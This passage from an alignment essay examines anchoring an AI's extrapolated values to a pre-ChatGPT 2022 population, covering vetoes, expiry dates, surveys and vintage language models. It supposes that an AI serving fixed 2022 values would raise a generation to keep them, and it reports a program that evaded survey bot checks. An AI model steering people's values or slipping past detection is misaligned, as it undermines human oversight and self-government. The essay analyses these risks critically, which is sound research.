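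The duty would also put a rule into the starting procedure that reflection could never remove, which is Arbital's objection to including mammals in the base. That seems acceptable here, because it is hard to imagine people regretting having to count their grandchildren's interests.

The bigger problem is that trustees decide what is good for other people. Yudkowsky's rule is that a friend's considered disagreement settles the matter. He mentions parents and children as an exception, and calls that exception dangerous. Parents' authority ends when the child grows up, but trustees from 2022 would still be deciding for Maya when she was sixty.

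#### Moving the date

In a later letter, Jefferson proposed that the constitution provide for its own revision at regular intervals, and he again used mortality tables to arrive at about 19 years. An anchor that moved on this schedule would first include later-born people in 2041, among them Maya at 17. It would also replace the Ruth of 2022 with a Ruth who had lived with chatbots for 19 years, which defeats the purpose of having an anchor. The designers could add only the later-born people and leave everyone else as they were in 2022, but the base would then combine people from different decades, with the drawbacks already described for personal anchor dates.

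Another safeguard is to have the idealized anchor population approve each move to a later population. If the people of 2022 approved the population of 2041, who then approved the population of 2060, each move could be small but together they could add up to a change that the people of 2022 would have rejected. Requiring the people of 2022 to approve every move would prevent this drift, but it would give them permanent control over who joins the anchor population.

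#### Modelled people

An AI could instead work out what Maya would have valued if she had grown up without AI. Whether anyone could model such a person accurately depends largely on the data, but even with a perfect model, it would be unclear whom it represents. Which child a couple has depends on the exact moment of conception, so a world without chatbots would soon contain different children, and Maya probably wouldn't be among them. The designers could keep her genes and imagine a different childhood for her, but they would then be replacing a real woman's values with those of someone who never lived, and the two might disagree on everything that matters to this proposal.

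The stand-ins would also gain influence over time, making up half of the base by the mid-2060s. The designers' assumptions about families, schools and friendships would then matter as much as the values of everyone who was alive in 2022. A few real children are growing up without AI, but many of their parents also reject much of modern life, so these children couldn't represent the rest.

#### An expiry date

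A term of 19 or 40 years would follow Jefferson most closely, and it fits one of the ideas behind CEV. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" and did not expect people to use it forever. As people became wiser, their actual votes would come to match their idealized wishes, and direct voting could replace CEV.

With an anchor population, the people who took over would be those AI had influenced most. An AI that served the values of 2022 would also know when its term ended, and it would have decades to raise a generation that would renew those values. It would have a strong reason to do so, just as an AI that serves Bob's values as they were on one day has a reason to keep him from changing. Madison's worries apply too. People would compete to control the successor as the date approached, and a gap between two superintelligent systems could be far more dangerous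 than a gap between two governments.

An expiry date also does little good if the AI has already done things that nobody can undo. Jefferson wanted to void any debt still unpaid when the term ended, and an equivalent rule would forbid the AI from doing anything people couldn't later reverse. But that would rule out much of what people might want a superintelligence for, such as permanent changes to human biology.

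#### A veto

A veto could work like the Last Judge or the contributors' vote on CEV, except that everyone living, including later-born adults, would vote. The plan would still come from the idealized people of 2022. As with the veto suggested for today's Ruth, AI influence could lead voters to block a plan but not to write one, so it would have less effect than if later-born people were part of the extrapolated population.

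Arbital would have the AI remove strategic thinking from the idealized contributors, so that they don't reject a tolerable plan in the hope of a better one. Nobody can do this to real voters, so they would bargain. If the AI kept offering new plans until one passed, the voters would in effect be choosing its goals. Yudkowsky sees the same problem with programmers who keep adjusting CEV until they like the result. He would allow them about three tries, which he counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future; sixteen tries would be 4 bits. Giving voters a veto, but having the AI shut down safely if they rejected three plans, would put a similar limit on what an AI-influenced public could change.

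For an AI built in the next few decades, trustees combined with a veto seem to give later-born people the most protection for the least AI influence. The weak point is how to count the votes. In 2045, fewer than one adult in ten will have been born after the anchor date, so a veto that needed a majority of adults would give Maya's generation almost no power. A separate veto for later-born adults would fix this, but then people who had lived with chatbots all their lives would have the power to stop the AI.

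## Modelling a pre-AI population without AI-era data

The AI has to find out what people valued in 2022. It can't interview them as they were then, because they have since lived through four more years, and many have used chatbots. It has to rely on records that people made before the anchor date, or on a model built from such records.

### What surveys recorded before ChatGPT

The World Values Survey, which has polled people internationally in waves since 1981, is probably the best direct record of values. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, interviewers put about 290 questions to more than 90,000 adults in more than 60 countries, including which qualities children should learn at home, how important religion is, and whether divorce or homosexuality can ever be justified. The General Social Survey has asked Americans many similar questions since 1972. It ran in 2021 and 2022, so it also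 shows which way American opinion was moving before ChatGPT.

Both surveys keep each person's answers together, which is more useful than a table of national averages. A record might show that one Kenyan woman thinks divorce is never justified, trusts her neighbours and wants her daughters to go to university. An AI could try to model a person from a record like that.

The surveys cover only adults, so they miss the roughly 30% of people alive in 2022 who were under 18, for whom the anchor date matters most. The seventh wave also reached only a few countries in sub-Saharan Africa. In a country with 1,200 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, but a minority that makes up 2% of the country has only about 24 respondents and a margin of about 20 points. The survey dates also vary, with Americans answering in 2017, before the pandemic, and Britons in 2022.

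Surveys rarely record the reasons for people's answers. Suppose that two volunteers, Ruth and Daniel, both answered "never" when asked whether programs should counsel people in distress. Ruth thought programs weren't capable of it, while Daniel believed that someone in despair is owed the attention of another human being. News that programs can now hold a conversation would change Ruth's answer but not Daniel's. Their survey records are identical, though, and an AI that idealized both in the same way would be wrong about either Ruth or Daniel.

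CEV also gives more weight to strong, clear preferences, but surveys measure strength crudely. On a scale from 1 to 10, one person might choose 10 only for beliefs she would go to prison for, while another chooses it for anything he agrees with.

### Why later surveys can't fill the gaps

Researchers could find the same respondents, show them their old answers and ask what they had in mind. But people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so respondents influenced by a chatbot would probably attribute some of their newer thinking to their 2022 selves. Those who still hold their old views can probably explain them, but those who have given them up may describe them unfairly, and the anchor date is meant mainly to protect the views that people have since given up.

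New online surveys may also include answers from AI rather than people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys on its own. Its answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's, and it evaded the checks meant to catch it. Westwood argues that survey researchers can no longer assume, as they long have, that a coherent answer comes from a person.

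Other researchers think Westwood exaggerates. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue, in a reply they posted themselves after the journal rejected it, that Westwood and two later papers conflate separate risks. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an opinion piece in Research Live, adds that Westwood showed what a program can do in a closed environment, and that well-designed surveys on careful platforms can keep the risk down.

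The two sides disagree about how many survey answers come from programs, and an experiment with one program can't settle that. The dispute matters less than it seems to for an anchor population, because even a perfect filter would leave only human respondents, who have had four years of AI influence. Interviewing people at their front doors would have the same problem.

Writing from before the cutoff date is a better source for people's reasons, which they explained in letters, court testimony, sermons, interviews and many online arguments. Nobody could read all of it, but developers can train a language model on it.

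### Language models that stop at a date

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of a longer one) in a text. Developers run it through billions of tokens and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts well. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text it receives. A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen date.

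Telling a modern model to answer as if it were still 2022 would be much cheaper, but later knowledge can still affect its answers. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found this in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* when ordinary models predicted a company's risks from its earnings calls and election winners from the candidates' biographies. Zhang (2026) writes in *TEMPO* that instructions to ignore later events fail when those events are causally related to the question. Deleting facts from the model doesn't work either, since a fact that is off limits for one cutoff date is legitimate evidence for a later one. Zhang trained models to use only evidence from before a given date, which cut leakage of later information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This helps with testing forecasts, but it targets claims about events, not the model's general outlook.

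Another shortcut is to give a modern model extra training on old text. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 3 models, making a separate version to represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. However, even the thirteenth-century model was first trained on modern web text.

Training from scratch avoids this. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present the largest vintage model they know of, trained on English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM, by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, has a training cutoff just before the First World War. A group of economic historians trained the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion parameters each, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke models as "aggregate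 witnesses" to the textual culture of their era. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918.

Researchers in finance have built dated models that come much closer to the anchor date. They need such models because a model trained on text about a market crash can't be used to test whether anyone could have predicted it. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a model on about 7 billion tokens written by the end of 1999. They then added about 65 billion more, one year at a time, and saved a copy for each year up to 2024. The 2021 copy is the last one trained entirely on text from before ChatGPT.

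| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Later material found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym's models | 8 and 70 billion | 38 GB of historical text, on top of Llama 3 | One per century | Everything Llama 3 had read |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, the finance models in a chat version | Under 2 billion | About 70 billion tokens | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | None in a test on US presidents |
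| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 | Later books and translations, 0.04% to 0.38% of the text |

Some older models can serve as vintage models, though they weren't built for that purpose. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists several open models whose training text ended in September 2020, including Pythia, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They provide a rough snapshot of what people wrote before ChatGPT, and it stays fixed unless someone trains them further.

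Developers' stated training cutoffs need checking. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares them with measured ones. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave August 2023, the model itself gave 2021, and the benchmark found breaks in its knowledge in April and August 2023. A model's verb tenses are also evidence of its cutoff, because people write about past years in the past tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* estimates the cutoffs of 13 models this way, with an average error of about ten months. This method would expose a "2022" model trained mostly on text from 2025, but not one with a small amount of later text mixed in.

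#### How much text there is

A shortage of text limits the size of the historical models. By a common rule of thumb, developers need about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Kocur points out that the hand-annotated corpus of nineteenth-century Polish, which has about a million words, would support a model of about a hundred thousand parameters. His own corpus of 6.7 billion tokens supports about 350 million.

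An English model of 2022 wouldn't have this problem. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained dated models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 250 tokens per parameter for the largest. They found that scale closed much of the gap between dated and unrestricted models. Their training text came from the web since 2013, sorted by timestamp.

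For people who speak a language with little text online, researchers would have to model the anchor population from translations, outsiders' accounts, or a few survey answers. This would be more like modelling the Polish of 1900 than the English of 2022.

### How later text gets in

Builders of vintage models usually date a document by its catalogue record, but the recorded date may not be when the text was written. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first year, so volumes printed long after 1913 passed the filter.

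Kocur checked almost 4,000 scanned documents from the Internet Archive and found that 13 came from collections of modern books still in copyright. None of them could be identified from the archive's date field. Searching the text for modern words works better but produces false positives. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, a document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan ran until then, and an encyclopedia entry seemed to be about 1989 because 1289 had been misread. Translations can also be misdated, since a library may file a book under the period of the original even if the translator lived much later.

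Converting printed pages into digital text can add errors. Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription systems, which are language models that read images, sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

For a 2022 cutoff, the main danger is web pages edited since then. An article dated 2019 may contain a paragraph from 2025. A copy archived in October 2022 is safer because it can't contain anything written later.

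Even small leaks could strongly affect a model's answers to questions about AI. If 0.38% of a trillion tokens came from after the cutoff date, that would be 3.8 billion tokens, more than half of Kocur's corpus. Spread over every subject, they would hardly affect what the model had learned about divorce or taxes. But people in 2022 had written very little about living with a chatbot, so the leaked text on that subject could outweigh the earlier text.

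#### Fine-tuning and grading

There were no chatbot conversations in 1930, so the builders of a vintage model have to make training examples from other sources. For their model, talkie, Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To improve its conversation, they had one of Anthropic's Claude models grade its replies, then trained it on chats with another Claude model. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A smaller version also began to answer in lists, in the style of a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that grading by a modern AI inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930, and they hope to use vintage models as graders in future.

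Fine-tuning of this kind is a serious problem for the proposal because it brings AI influence into the model of the population, even though the anchor date excludes that influence from the population itself.

Screening the examples helps only partly. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, fine-tuned their models on about 425,000 examples, about 67,000 of them written by GPT-3. They had GPT-4.1 discard any example that seemed to depend on knowledge from after 1999, such as companies, products, events or terms. This screen relied on a modern AI to judge what was modern, and it would pass an example that had a modern attitude to marriage but no modern facts.

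Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. Each answer in their fine-tuning examples had to come from a passage written before 1913, and it could use only words from that passage plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". The resulting chatbot won 46.5% of its comparisons with a vintage model fine-tuned on answers a modern AI had written freely, so the rule lowered quality only a little. But AI judges still helped decide which examples to keep. One could avoid all this by skipping fine-tuning and having the model continue an interview transcript. That would work for drawing out an opinion, but less well for simulating years of reflection.

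#### Checking facts and checking values

Most tests for leaks check whether a model knows about events after its cutoff. In one, He and colleagues gave their models a list of three successive US presidents and asked for the next. No model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events, and none fully and correctly described more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is weaker evidence against leaks than it seems, because the models knew little history in general. By the same standard, TypewriterLM could describe only 6% of the events *before* its cutoff, and talkie, the best of them, 35%. Google's Gemini, a modern model, selected the questions and graded the answers, so the test favoured events that people still find important today.

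Another test measures surprise, which is how improbable a model finds a piece of text:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

Kocur's largest model had a loss about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words that entered Polish after 1918 than on words from the period. It therefore gave each byte of a later word about one-ninth the probability, on average (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6). Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

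No comparable test exists for values. Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into their model unnoticed, because finding them would require drawing out particular answers and judging them. A date is enough to tell whether knowledge of a presidency leaked in. But if a model of 2022 describes a chatbot as a good friend to confide in, the answer alone doesn't show where the model learned it. Some people in 2022 might have said that after reading a novel about robots, and a great many people have said it since.

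### Simulated respondents

To serve as a snapshot, a model would have to answer as particular people. Researchers already do this with ordinary language models by giving them a description of a person and having them fill in a questionnaire as that person would. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) found that simulated answers tended to match real ones less closely in two non-Western countries than in the United States. In all three countries, the simulated participants were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones.

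That error is awkward here because idealization is supposed to make people better informed, and some of its defenders expect it to make them kinder. If the model of the starting population is already too well informed, an AI would overestimate how far reflection had moved people, or attribute to the real people of 2022 views found only in the model.

A model could also capture a group's most common view and still represent its members poorly. Suppose 70% of older Brazilian women oppose something. If a model simulates all of them as opposed, it is right about 70% of them but leaves out the dissenters. Moral progress has often started with dissenters, so idealizing the values of a population without them might lead to worse values than the real population would have reached.

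Researchers can use the old surveys to check whether a model accurately predicts the answers of both unusual and typical people, without any AI-era data. They could give the model 250 of a respondent's answers from 2021 and have it predict the other 40. Perfect scores are unlikely because people don't always agree with themselves. Many people in Kiley and Vaisey's panels gave one answer, then another, then the first again. A model that predicts someone's answers about as well as the person's own earlier answers do has probably learned as much as it can from a survey.

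Idealization requires the modelled Ruth to follow new arguments, notice contradictions in her own views and talk to other people for years, which is much harder than filling in a questionnaire. Current vintage models are far too weak for this. He and colleagues' versions won only 13% to 17% of their comparisons with a modern model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. A much larger model trained on text up to 2022 might do better, since enough text exists. But recent progress in reasoning has come partly from new training methods in which AI systems produce or grade much of the material, and a vintage model would have to do without these methods or accept the AI influence that comes with them.

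Another option is to let a modern AI do the reasoning and consult the vintage model about what matters to Ruth at each step. This separates her values from the thinking done on her behalf, and Carlsmith doubts that such a separation is possible for real people.

### Moving forward from an anchor

A few projects have tried to infer the values of a later time from those of an earlier one. ProgressGym sets three tasks of this kind, using its nine century models as stand-ins for people. To measure a model's values, Qiu and colleagues give it a long questionnaire on moral dilemmas and worldviews and condense the answers into 19 numbers. They then score the similarity of two such sets, with 1 for a perfect match.

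In the Follow task, an AI receives each century's preferences in turn and has to stay close to them. In Predict, it receives the same preferences but scores points for being close to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the model representing the people also trains on what the AI writes, so each influences the other. The AI does well if the people still end up close to where history took them, or further ahead.

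Qiu and colleagues compared an AI that updates to each century's preferences with one that extends the trend and adopts the values it expects two centuries later. If support for a view rose from 0.2 in one century to 0.4 in the next, the second AI would act as if support were already 0.8.

| Task | Full marks | Best score by updating | Best score by extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.75 |
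| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Extending the trend didn't help under the stronger of the two training methods Qiu and colleagues tried, even on the task that rewards foresight, but under the weaker method it did better at both Follow and Predict. They call these results exploratory and concede that their century models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On questions about basic moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the answers could also be similar because all nine models are built on Llama 3.

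#### Forecasting survey answers

An informal project tested how well language models could predict Americans' answers to 16 General Social Survey questions in 2024 from the answers given in 2010. The predictions missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, against 9.2 for a simple baseline, and got the direction of change right 94% of the time. But the models had read text from after 2010, so some of this accuracy was hindsight.

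A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey. It predicted that 69% of Americans would accept homosexual relationships, but the survey found 55%. Acceptance had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and GPT-4o predicted that the rise would continue when acceptance instead fell. A guess of no change since 2021 would have missed by 7 points instead of 14. It isn't clear how much of the fall was real, because 2024 was a bitter election year and the survey had changed how it collected answers.

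A good forecaster with no AI-era data could estimate what people would have come to think by 2026 without chatbots, which the natural-shifts objective requires and nobody can observe. The gap between the forecast and real opinion would then measure AI influence, but it would also include the forecasting error. With errors of 6 points or more, an effect of 2 or 3 points would be undetectable.

Even a perfect forecast of people's opinions would not give their idealized values. Opinions change because people learn things, but also because older people die, leaders switch sides and voters get tired of a subject. A forecaster has to predict the effects of all of these, while CEV keeps only the changes that people would endorse on reflection. If the fall in 2024 was a backlash, a forecaster should have predicted it, but an idealization should include it only if the people who took part would stand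 by it after long thought.

The project's write-up suggests forecasting what people would think under stated conditions, such as abundance or careful deliberation. This is closer to idealization and can be tested. The deliberative poll in Dallas took place in September 2019, so the training data of a dated model that stops in 2018 would not include it. Researchers could give such a model the participants' first answers and the briefing papers and see whether it predicts how their opinions shifted over the weekend, including the sharp fall in Republican support for admitting fewer refugees. If it did well on many such polls, that would be some reason to trust its forecasts of what people would think after longer reflection. Nobody seems to have tried this.

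### Reconstructing people from what they left behind

A far more capable AI wouldn't have to rely on text. Under PreDCA, for example, the AI uses everything it knows about the physical world to infer what people's minds were doing before it was switched on. Phone records, receipts, the contents of Ruth's bookshelf and her sister's memories would all be evidence.

In an online discussion of PreDCA, one participant pointed out that the AI has only present evidence of the past, such as a photograph or the furniture someone bought. People could therefore mislead it by destroying or faking evidence. Another participant replied that physical events are so closely connected that doing this would leave traces, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would find. The first participant agreed that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough, and whether anyone could prove a lower limit.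 Blowing up many things at once might destroy more information than could be recovered from what was left.

The defender also argued that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would understand the present so poorly that people could easily switch it off. That doesn't follow if the information no longer exists. Suppose Ruth changed her mind about something on a walk in 2021, told nobody, and later forgot. An AI could understand today's world in great detail and still have no way to find out that she had changed her mind. The defender granted that if recovering the past is physically impossible, the design might be slightly more dangerous in a very capable system.

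Modelling a pre-AI anchor population doesn't require recreating every thought its members had, because the aim is to learn what they wanted. One participant in the discussion thought that anyone with a large enough digital footprint had probably left sufficient records. That is plausible for someone who writes long emails, but a farmer in Peru who shared a phone with his brothers left much less, as did most of the world's poorest people. Some members of the anchor population have also died since 2022, and their memories are lost.

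CEV makes this unevenness worse because it discounts muddled wishes. An AI with little evidence about the farmer would find many accounts of his values equally plausible, and it could mistake its own uncertainty for muddle in his wishes. His wishes would then count for less than Ruth's because he left fewer emails. To avoid this, the AI would have to idealize many possible versions of him separately. If 60 of 100 possible versions objected weakly to a plan and 40 objected strongly, the AI should conclude that he objects, but that it doesn't know how strongly.

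Faked evidence could be a bigger problem for this proposal than for most uses of historical records, because anyone who altered the record of what people valued in 2022 could change the AI's goal. A government or a religious movement would have a strong reason to add a few million fake forum posts that favour its values. Archivists can make this harder now by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of existing survey files, web archives and library scans, since any later change to a file would change its fingerprint. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal changes made between 2022 and their publication, or correct for the people missing from the archives.
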